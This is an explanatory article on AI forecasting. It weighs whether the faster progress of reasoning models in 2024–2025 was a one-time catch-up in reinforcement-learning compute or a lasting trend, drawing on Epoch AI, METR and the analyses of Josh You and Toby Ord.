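# Were the reasoning-model gains of 2024–2025 a one-time catch-up or a lasting faster trend? What AI forecasts should assume

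## Reasoning models, reinforcement learning compute and the 2024–2025 jump

The best large language models, AI systems that generate text, improved faster in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years by several broad measures. The speed-up began around the time OpenAI, and soon its competitors, started using reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to reason through problems. In RL, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. Developers had previously put very little computing power into RL, and they increased it much faster than they could increase their total spending. Forecasters disagree about whether the faster progress will last. If it came from scaling up RL from almost nothing, it should fade once RL becomes expensive. If it came from something that can keep growing, forecasts should assume the faster trend will continue.

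### Pretraining, RL training and inference

Compute is the arithmetic that chips do for a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can spend it in three places.

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then train the base model in further stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer and makes the model more useful to talk to.

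The RL training discussed here relies on rewards that a program can verify. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program grades each one, and an update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. The cycle then repeats. A task together with its setting and automatic grader is called an RL environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how to build one for programming. The builder takes a bug that the maintainers of a public code repository have already fixed, gives the model the broken version, and counts the task as solved if the model's patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

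Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before they answer. This training can work even if the grader checks only the final answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers. The model still learned to write long chains of reasoning, which raised its accuracy.

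RL compute is the computation that this stage takes, including every token of every attempt. Which training steps count toward it is partly a matter of convention. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was trained in several steps because the trial version, R1-Zero, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed several languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected thousands of example dialogues to start from, applied RL, fine-tuned the model on a selection of outputs, and ran a second RL stage for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

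Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Letting a model write more before it answers is an older idea, but Epoch AI notes that models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains of thought. After RL training, longer reasoning brought predictable gains. The effects of RL training and inference compute are hard to separate because RL training makes long answers worth the extra compute, and developers increased both in the same months.

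The developer pays for pretraining and RL training once, but pays for inference on every question. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the model answers ten billion questions. Training then adds one cent to the cost of each answer, or half a cent if the number of questions doubles. If generating an answer also costs one cent and the model starts writing ten times as many tokens, each answer would cost ten cents to generate, however many questions the model answers.

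RL training started so small that for a while developers could scale it with little effect on total training compute. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 units to 110, or 9%. If RL already uses 100 units, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 units to 1,100. Once RL compute is about as large as pretraining compute, a point called parity, more RL raises the total almost in proportion. Past parity, a developer cannot keep scaling RL much faster than its total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year in 2025.

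### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

Growth rates matter so much because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute. Each order of magnitude, that is, each factor of ten, adds a step of roughly the same size. If S is a model's score and C the compute that went into it, then

S = a + b · log₁₀ C

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds b to the score, and so does going from 100 to 1,000, although that step takes a hundred times as many extra units. A developer who wants to gain b every year has to multiply compute by ten every year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the yearly gain is 0.6b, and if compute stops growing, this source of progress stops too. Better algorithms and better data can still raise the score at a given level of compute, so the formula describes only part of what happens.

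The pattern is empirical, and researchers have studied it most closely for pretraining. The public evidence for RL is thinner. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, includes two charts of accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against training compute, and the other against the compute o1 used while answering. Both show compute on a logarithmic axis, and accuracy climbs smoothly in both. Epoch AI saw a similar shape in DeepSeek's chart for R1, but knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training. Accuracy on any exam also cannot keep rising by equal steps, because it stops at 100%.

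### From o1 to GPT-5

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME papers, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI raised o1's score without further training by using more compute at inference. The majority answer among 64 attempts was right 83% of the time, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function gave 93%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that o1's reasoning training improved performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, about as much as nine times more pretraining compute would have.

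The full o1 followed in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built on its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, with benchmark scores very similar to o1's. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. In April OpenAI released o3, with ten times the training compute of o1, which Epoch AI interprets as ten times the RL compute, not the total. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By then reasoning models were the norm among leading models, and Epoch AI's trend analysis treats every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

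OpenAI may have made all of this progress without a new base model. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o's pretrained base, and they credit 18 months of gains to RL and other post-training. The claim comes from an industry newsletter, not OpenAI, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, bigger pretraining runs cannot explain OpenAI's gains in that period, but we still would not know how much came from more RL and how much from longer answers. However, the same article says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from scaling up pretraining.

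### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Models approach the maximum score on any single exam too quickly for it to show a trend over several years, so most of the debate about this period depends on two broader measures.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

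p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes people time t, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It was about 110 minutes for o3, while *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long they take the AI.

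Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same speed.

Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute tasks. An AI therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Part of any change in the doubling time could come from where the models are on that curve.

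The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is close to item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different tests. The method estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, and a model gains more from doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

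The ECI covers far more than software tasks, but its unit has no intuitive meaning. It also has the faults of its benchmarks, including the possibility that developers train for them, and older scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index to new results.

### Level shifts and slope changes

A trend can speed up through a level shift, which raises it once without changing its slope, or a slope change, which makes it rise faster from then on. For example, an invented index that stands at 100 and has been gaining 6 points a year would, at that rate, reach 124 in four years and 160 in ten. Either kind of change would bring those dates forward.

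| From year 0 | Years to reach 124 | Years to reach 160 |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend goes on: 6 points a year | 4 | 10 |
| Level shift: a jump of 6 points, then 6 a year | 3 | 9 |
| Slope change: 12 points a year | 2 | 5 |
| 12 points a year for two years, then 6 again | 2 | 8 |

The level shift brings every date forward by one year. The slope change halves the time needed to reach any given level, so it matters more for longer-range forecasts. If the faster growth ends after two years, the index stays 12 points above its old path, which amounts to a level shift spread over two years. In year 2, an analyst can't distinguish that case from a lasting slope change because the index has followed the same path in both, yet the forecast dates for reaching 160 differ by three years.

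The lines that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI show both a jump and a faster trend. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models starts at about 137, while the line for other models is near 133. The reasoning line then rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other.

### The open question

Forecasters need to estimate the post-parity rate, which is how fast capabilities will improve once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute and can grow only as fast as total training compute. People interpret the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 in three ways. The catch-up reading is that it came from this catch-up in RL compute and will end at parity. A second reading is that most of the gains came from letting models think longer, so further progress of this kind would make each answer more expensive to generate. The durable-trend reading is that the faster rate will continue after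 parity.

Timing does little to separate these views. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), heavier use of RL, larger inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. The trend lines bend at about that time, whichever of the three caused the change.

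## The case that the gains were a one-time catch-up

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, set out the catch-up argument in May 2025, a month after OpenAI released o3. He expected growth in RL compute to slow to the growth rate of total training compute within about a year, after which progress in reasoning models might slow as well. The claim about compute is close to arithmetic, but the claim about progress needs further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those.

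### How fast RL compute was growing

The growth rate comes from a single comparison, the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3. OpenAI showed it on a chart of AIME scores when it launched o3, but the presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured. Josh You inferred that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about ten thousand times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. If the axis included pretraining, a model with so little compute would probably be hopeless at competition mathematics, and OpenAI would have to have trained many versions of o1 on highly incomplete pretraining runs.

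The full o3 came out four months after the full o1, and OpenAI first announced the two models a little over three months apart. Josh You allowed for a gap of three to five months. A tenfold increase every three months is a factor of 10,000 in a year, compared with 1,000 for every four months and about 250 for every five. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four a year.

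### How far RL compute had to go

OpenAI has not published the amount of RL compute behind o1, so You used the similarly capable R1 as a stand-in. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly two trillion generated tokens, and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs were above 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of about 170 times, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The Decoder's news report on the analysis, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example of a run that large.

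Two other sources agreed that RL spending had started small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and billions. By You's conversion, hundreds of millions of dollars buys more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of a frontier run. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described labs' RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining.

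You's factor of 170 is the gap to the largest training runs anyone had carried out, which is the right limit only for a company that can afford one. R1's RL stage had already used about 20% as much compute as the pretraining of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek's RL compute would have matched pretraining on that model after growing only fivefold. A company that can afford a frontier-sized run could also put a frontier-sized RL stage on a smaller base model. Its RL compute would then exceed the base model's pretraining compute some months before reaching the frontier.

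### When the two lines meet

Let t be the number of months from the start and k the number of months that a tenfold increase in RL compute takes. RL compute reaches the frontier when

6 × 10²³ · 10^(t/k) = 10²⁶ · 4^(t/12)

Taking logarithms gives

t = 2.22 / (1/k − 0.05)

The 2.22 is the starting gap in orders of magnitude. The 0.05 is how many orders of magnitude the frontier itself grows each month, and RL compute has to make up that growth too. The table gives the result for You's three growth rates, and shows how it would change if R1 were a poor guide and the true starting point were ten times lower or higher.

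| A tenfold increase takes | Start at 6 × 10²² FLOP | Start at 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Start at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 22 months | 15 months | 8 months |

In the middle column, convergence falls between September 2025 and April 2026, counting from R1's release in January 2025. A tenfold error in the starting point moves that date by only four to seven months, so the secrecy about o1 weakens the argument only slightly. The growth rate matters more. If RL compute had grown tenfold every eight months, convergence would have taken two and a half years, and the single jump from o1 to o3 is weak evidence that growth would continue at the assumed rate.

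Counting FLOP may also put the date slightly too late. A commenter on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a post on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. During RL the model generates its attempts token by token, and the chips spend much of that time reading the model's parameters from memory instead of calculating. The commenter roughly estimated that chips run at about 12% of their theoretical maximum arithmetic rate in this phase, compared with about 40% in pretraining. RL would then use as much chip time as pretraining when its FLOP count was only a quarter to a third as large. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, a developer would reach that point two or three months before parity in FLOP.

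### What the next tenfold increase costs

Growth slows over several steps rather than stopping abruptly at parity. The next table holds pretraining compute fixed at 1 and shows how much each tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total. The last column shows how long that rise takes if total compute grows fourfold a year.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total compute | Total multiplied by | Time needed |
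|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 | 19 months |

In the first row, the budget is not a constraint, and the pace depends on how quickly researchers can find tasks and get larger runs to work. In the second row, ordinary budget growth can cover a tenfold increase at about the pace OpenAI set between o1 and o3. From parity on, the same increase takes 15 months even if the developer gives all of its extra compute to RL, and 20 months if it scales RL and pretraining together.

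### How much progress would slow

To estimate capability from compute, You relied on the logarithmic pattern in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts. A developer whose RL compute grows tenfold every four months gets three tenfold increases a year. At fourfold growth a year, it gets 0.6 of a tenfold increase, so RL scaling would add a fifth as much capability per year as before.

That is a large drop in one input, but overall progress would fall by less. Suppose capabilities had been improving by one unit a year, and RL scaling raised this to two. After parity, the extra unit would shrink to 0.2, and progress would continue at 1.2 units a year, provided that pretraining, algorithms and everything else contributed as before. The doubling time of the time horizon would fall from seven months to 3.5, then rise to a little under six. On these assumptions, progress would return most of the way to its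 old rate. A complete return would require something else to get worse, because RL has become a second kind of training that can keep growing alongside pretraining.

You himself wrote only that progress may slow. The LessWrong commenter on chip efficiency was also cautious, saying that the slope after parity would probably differ from the slope in the years when pretraining dominated the cost. On that view, a trend line fitted through 2025 is of little use for forecasting later years, and the new trend can be seen only in 2026 and 2027.

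### How large the one-time gain was

Two estimates published on LessWrong, based on METR's time horizons, address how far ahead of the old trend AI would be after a one-time catch-up ended. They differ by more than a factor of two.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (Jurkovic, 2025) compared two extrapolations of METR's data, one using the seven-month doubling time seen since 2019 and the other the four-month doubling time seen since 2024. The faster trend reached software tasks of one working month (167 hours) by the end of 2027, two years before the slower one. Jurkovic thought the faster trend was the better guide. In August 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about AI compute, replied that the recent acceleration was plausibly RL compute catching up with pretraining, and that the catch-up was nearly complete. If the acceleration stopped soon, he wrote, it would only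 have moved the older trend forward once, by less than a year. He also expected growth in training compute to slow after 2026, which could erase that gain by the early 2030s.

METR's figures at the time fit Nesov's estimate. *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong listed GPT-5's 50% time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4. Another commenter on Jurkovic's post put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about five minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives 88 minutes by August 2025. GPT-5's 137 minutes was 0.6 of a doubling above that, or four to five months ahead of that trend.

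The answer depends on the starting point, however. The same commenter put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at nine minutes, when the seven-month trend from GPT-4 would have given about 20. Models had fallen roughly eight months behind the trend before reasoning models arrived. Measured from GPT-4o, GPT-5 was about a year ahead of a seven-month trend, but much of that fast growth made up for the earlier shortfall.

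The larger estimate appeared in early 2026 in another LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*. It applies a recent doubling time of 3.5 months to all of 2024 and 2025, then assumes that progress begins to slow in 2026 and returns to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years at the fast rate contain about 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the slow rate. The 3.4 extra doublings make time horizons about ten times longer, a gain that would have taken another two years on the old trend.

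The two estimates use the same logic. If the fast period lasts T months with a doubling time of D months, and the old doubling time is seven months, then

lead in months = T · (7/D − 1)

Most of the disagreement comes down to the values of T and D.

| Fast period | Doubling time | Lead over the old trend | Time horizon longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 (11 months) | 4 months | 8 months | 2.3 |
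| September 2024 to December 2025 (16 months) | 3.5 months | 16 months | 4.9 |
| January 2024 to December 2025 (24 months) | 4 months | 18 months | 5.9 |
| January 2024 to December 2025 (24 months) | 3.5 months | 24 months | 11 |

The first row measures from o1-preview to when Nesov was writing, and the result matches his "less than a year". The last row is the later post's calculation, which differs partly because the fast trend had continued for longer by then.

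Another part comes from a change in the measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By the formula, models gain three and a half months on the old trend each year with a 165-day doubling time, and seven and a half months with a 131-day doubling time. The revision roughly doubled the apparent gain, even though companies were releasing models at the same pace.

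A two-year lead is probably too large for the catch-up reading. OpenAI did not release a reasoning model until September 2024, so RL scaling can hardly explain the fast growth in the first eight months of that year. Either something else sped up progress in early 2024, and may continue to do so after the RL catch-up ends, or part of the growth in those months was a recovery from the flat stretch after GPT-4. If the faster growth is counted from o1-preview and the doubling time is 3.5 months, the lead at the end of 2025 is about 16 months. An estimate of eight to 16 months fits the catch-up reading better than a firm ceiling of one year or an estimate of two years.

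*METR Time Horizons* also takes the size of the gain as evidence that capabilities depend less on total compute than people had thought. Training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons had grown at about the same rate. The extra tenfold gain came without any faster growth in total compute. This partly supports the catch-up reading, because gains should take little compute while a new kind of training is still small. But if companies can find one method that starts small and produces gains quickly, they may find another, and a forecast that assumes a permanent return to the old trend assumes that they will not.

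### Signs of a slowdown so far

Some readers of that post thought the slowdown had already begun. One observed that the time horizon at an 80% success rate stagnated after GPT-4, climbed quickly as RL scaled up, and returned to its earlier slope after o3, but at a higher level, as it would after a one-time shift. Figures that tdko listed in August 2025 also fit this pattern: GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 for o3 four months earlier. Other readers replied that the 50% time horizon showed no such bend, although the two measures had previously moved together. One relayed a view among METR staff that measurement noise was inflating the latest 50% estimates. There are too few models to tell which measure to trust.

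By contrast, forecasters who watched the 50% measure shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. By You's arithmetic, these models arrived as RL compute was converging with the frontier or shortly before, so they are weak evidence about the trend after that point.

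Later models may not offer a clean test either. In autumn 2026, Nesov estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest practical models had grown from about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026, as new hardware made bigger models affordable to train and run. He expected the next tenfold increase to take until 2028 and the one after that until 2032, and thought model size would probably never again grow as fast as it had in the year to September 2026. If he is right, a second one-time gain came soon after the first and could have hidden the slowdown that parity should have caused. Fast progress in 2026 would then be consistent with the catch-up reading, but the reading would also be harder to refute, since a defender could explain any year of fast progress by finding another input that had just jumped.

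### The weak points in You's argument

You listed several reasons why his own projection might fail, and they do not all push in the same direction.

He could not be sure how much compute OpenAI had used, and apart from R1, the models with published figures were of little help. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP in its RL stage and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰, yet both did well on benchmarks. Both had first been trained on worked examples written by other companies' reasoning models, so they could learn from those examples abilities that o1 and o3 had to develop through RL. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL compute a model used.

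Developers might run out of suitable tasks before they run out of chips. RL needs problems that are difficult, varied and easy to check, and it may be hard to find or create enough of them to keep scaling. RL compute might then stall short of parity, and the slowdown would come sooner than the compute arithmetic suggests. Josh You was also unsure how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to fields where a program cannot easily check an answer. If it carries over badly, the gains could be large on the benchmarks where RL works best but small elsewhere.

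Research overhead could have a similar effect. The arithmetic covers only the final training run, but a laboratory may run many experiments to find out which problems, reward models and techniques work, and these could cost far more than the run itself. If this overhead were permanent, it would leave less room for scaling than the table of tenfold steps implies, though You expected it to become less important as the methods matured.

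The remaining caveat is the most damaging to the catch-up reading. Most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data or algorithms while RL compute happened to be growing. If so, the faster progress could outlast the growth in compute, because researchers can keep improving tasks and training methods after parity. Josh You considered this possible but still thought rapid compute scaling was potentially a very important ingredient. He had no experiment that varied RL compute while holding data and algorithms fixed across two generations of models. OpenAI's chart comes closest, but it does not show whether o3 differed from o1 in anything besides compute.

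## The case that the gains came mostly from longer thinking and that training returns are poor

Josh You treated the gains of reasoning models as the result of RL compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in a series of 2025 essays that most of these gains came from letting models write much more before they answer, and that capability rises slowly with RL compute. If he is right, progress would slow more after parity than the catch-up argument alone implies.

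### Where the first reasoning models' gains came from

Separating the effect of RL training from the effect of longer answers requires comparing a reasoning model with its base model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted Epoch AI's benchmark scores for both models against the logarithm of the number of tokens they wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths fall close to a straight line, and the older model falls a little below that line.

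The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the gain from RL at equal answer length. The rest comes from moving along the line to longer answers. On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, those answers were up to 30 times as long. The table gives Ord's results in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
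|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord acknowledged that fitting a straight line exaggerates the ratio on the mock AIME, where scores are near the end of the scale. With a curve that flattens at both ends, longer answers still accounted for most of the gain. If his guess about the base model is wrong and Anthropic improved it before applying RL, the true gain from RL would be even smaller.

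Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to RL and half to longer answers. They measured RL's share by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, to the older model. Even with thinking off, the newer model wrote chains of thought about twice as long, so part of the gain they attributed to RL came from length. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

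The split still depends on the order in which the two changes are made. Ord starts with the older model, adds RL at the old answer length, and then lets the answers grow. Someone who lengthened the older model's answers first would probably gain little, since models without this training make poor use of long chains of thought, and adding RL would then seem to account for almost all of the improvement. Ord agrees that RL is what makes the long answers useful. His figures are better evidence of what the gains cost than of what caused them, because developers can get most of the improvement only by paying for extra tokens every time someone uses the model. By his rough estimate, RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while the longest answers cost 30 times as much to generate.

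### What the o1 and o3 charts imply

A developer turns a base model into a reasoning model only once, so forecasters also need to know what further increases in RL compute will bring. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated this from the two AIME charts that OpenAI published with o1. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord worked out that each covered a range of about 100x. He confirmed this in a later paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using a copy of the charts that had numbers.

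A hundred times more inference compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points for each tenfold increase. Ord rounds the second slope to half the first. If I is the factor by which a developer multiplies inference compute and R the factor for RL compute, the two bring the same gain when

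log₁₀ R = 2 · log₁₀ I, which means R = I²

Ten times more RL training compute improves performance about as much as three times more inference compute, and 10,000 times more RL compute improves it as much as 100 times more inference compute.

The o3 launch chart that Josh You used is based on a different version of the AIME and covers four orders of magnitude of RL compute, over which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord's round figure of 10,000 times more RL compute slightly overstates what is needed to go from 20% to 80%. The slope of the o1 chart implies about 4,300 times more, and the slope of the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times more.

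Ord found the same inference slope in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the mock AIME and in several OpenAI models' scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On other benchmarks, scores can level off below 80% or rise more slowly. There is much less evidence for the RL slope, because Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for anything besides the AIME, and other leading companies keep theirs confidential.

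Ord looked for indirect support by comparing models at equal scores. On the AIME, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same accuracy, which fits a tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Ord inferred from this pattern that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, so the GPT-5 comparison is not independent evidence for the rule. He had noted in the earlier essay that comparisons between released models also include gains from sources other than RL, which make RL look more effective than it is.

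Besides the tenfold increase in training compute, OpenAI (2025) reported a roughly tenfold increase in o3's reasoning at inference. At Ord's slopes, the extra reasoning would have added about twice as many points on the AIME as the extra RL. But OpenAI also reported that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, so some of the improvement came without a higher cost per answer.

Epoch AI has criticised this way of reading the charts, and academic groups have since measured the returns to RL compute on open models. Ord's rule summarises OpenAI's results on one mathematics exam in 2024 and early 2025 reasonably well, but it is less reliable for programming or for later training methods.

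### A million times more RL for one GPT-level step

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute for each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates, one by Andy Jones based on AI systems that play board games and one by Epoch AI, suggest that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By R = I², a gain of that size would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Ord called this an educated guess.

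If G is capability measured in GPT-level steps, and P, I and R are the factors by which pretraining, inference and RL compute grow, his rates amount to

G = ½ · log₁₀ P + ⅓ · log₁₀ I + ⅙ · log₁₀ R

The next table shows what each kind of compute would contribute if it grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for total training compute.

| Kind of compute | Increase needed for one step | Years needed at fourfold growth | Steps per year |
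|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100x | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Inference per answer | 1,000x | 5 | 0.2 |
| RL | 1,000,000x | 10 | 0.1 |

Newer data suggest a somewhat better rate for RL. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of models by training compute and answer length. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed roughly 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000. The paper concludes that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, compared with Ord's figure of 1.5. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. If R = I² still holds, a GPT-level step would take about 400,000 times more RL compute at a rate of 1.4, and about 40,000 times more if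 the factor is 14. Even a 40,000-fold increase would take more than seven years at fourfold annual growth, so the choice of estimate hardly affects Ord's conclusion.

The same analysis suggests that spending more inference compute on longer answers raises scores only up to a certain length, and that models with more training compute do better at any given length. The length at which scores peak has generally increased over time, but developers cannot keep replacing training with longer answers indefinitely.

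### How little feedback a long attempt gives

Ord offered a possible explanation for these poor returns in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared how many bits of information each kind of training gives a model to learn from. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

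In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then immediately sees the correct one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. This maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model knows which tokens are common, and it falls further as the model learns to use context to predict what comes next. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. As a check, he divided GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and also got 3.

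In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model writes the whole attempt before it gets any feedback. If it passes with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model passes half the time. At a 90% pass rate it is 0.47, and at 99% it is 0.08, so a model learns even less from each attempt at tasks it has nearly mastered.

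DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits of feedback per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. Feedback per token would keep shrinking as developers train models on longer tasks. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task of that kind takes about a million output tokens, which would yield at most a millionth of a bit per token.

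Ord accepted that this argument might be much weaker than it first seems. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment teaches a model little of use.

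RL has clearly succeeded since 2024, which is a reason not to convert bits directly into capability. To explain this success, Ord hypothesizes that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. DeepMind's game-playing agents fit this description. One was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe, and training an agent on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another. If language models behave similarly, progress on the benchmarks that developers train for will increasingly overstate progress elsewhere. The information argument gives a plausible reason for poor returns to RL, but the numerical estimate of those returns still depends on the charts.

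### Why this is gloomier than a one-time catch-up

Under the plain catch-up reading, continued RL scaling keeps progress slightly above its old rate, but on Ord's estimates it contributes very little. By the formula above, RL scaling added half a GPT-level step a year when RL compute grew tenfold every four months. At fourfold growth a year, it adds a tenth of a step a year.

Ord estimated in late 2025 that developers had already multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling total training cost. Another increase of that size would multiply total cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Ord calculated that to scale that run up a million times, xAI would have to replace every chip with five data centres the size of the original and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

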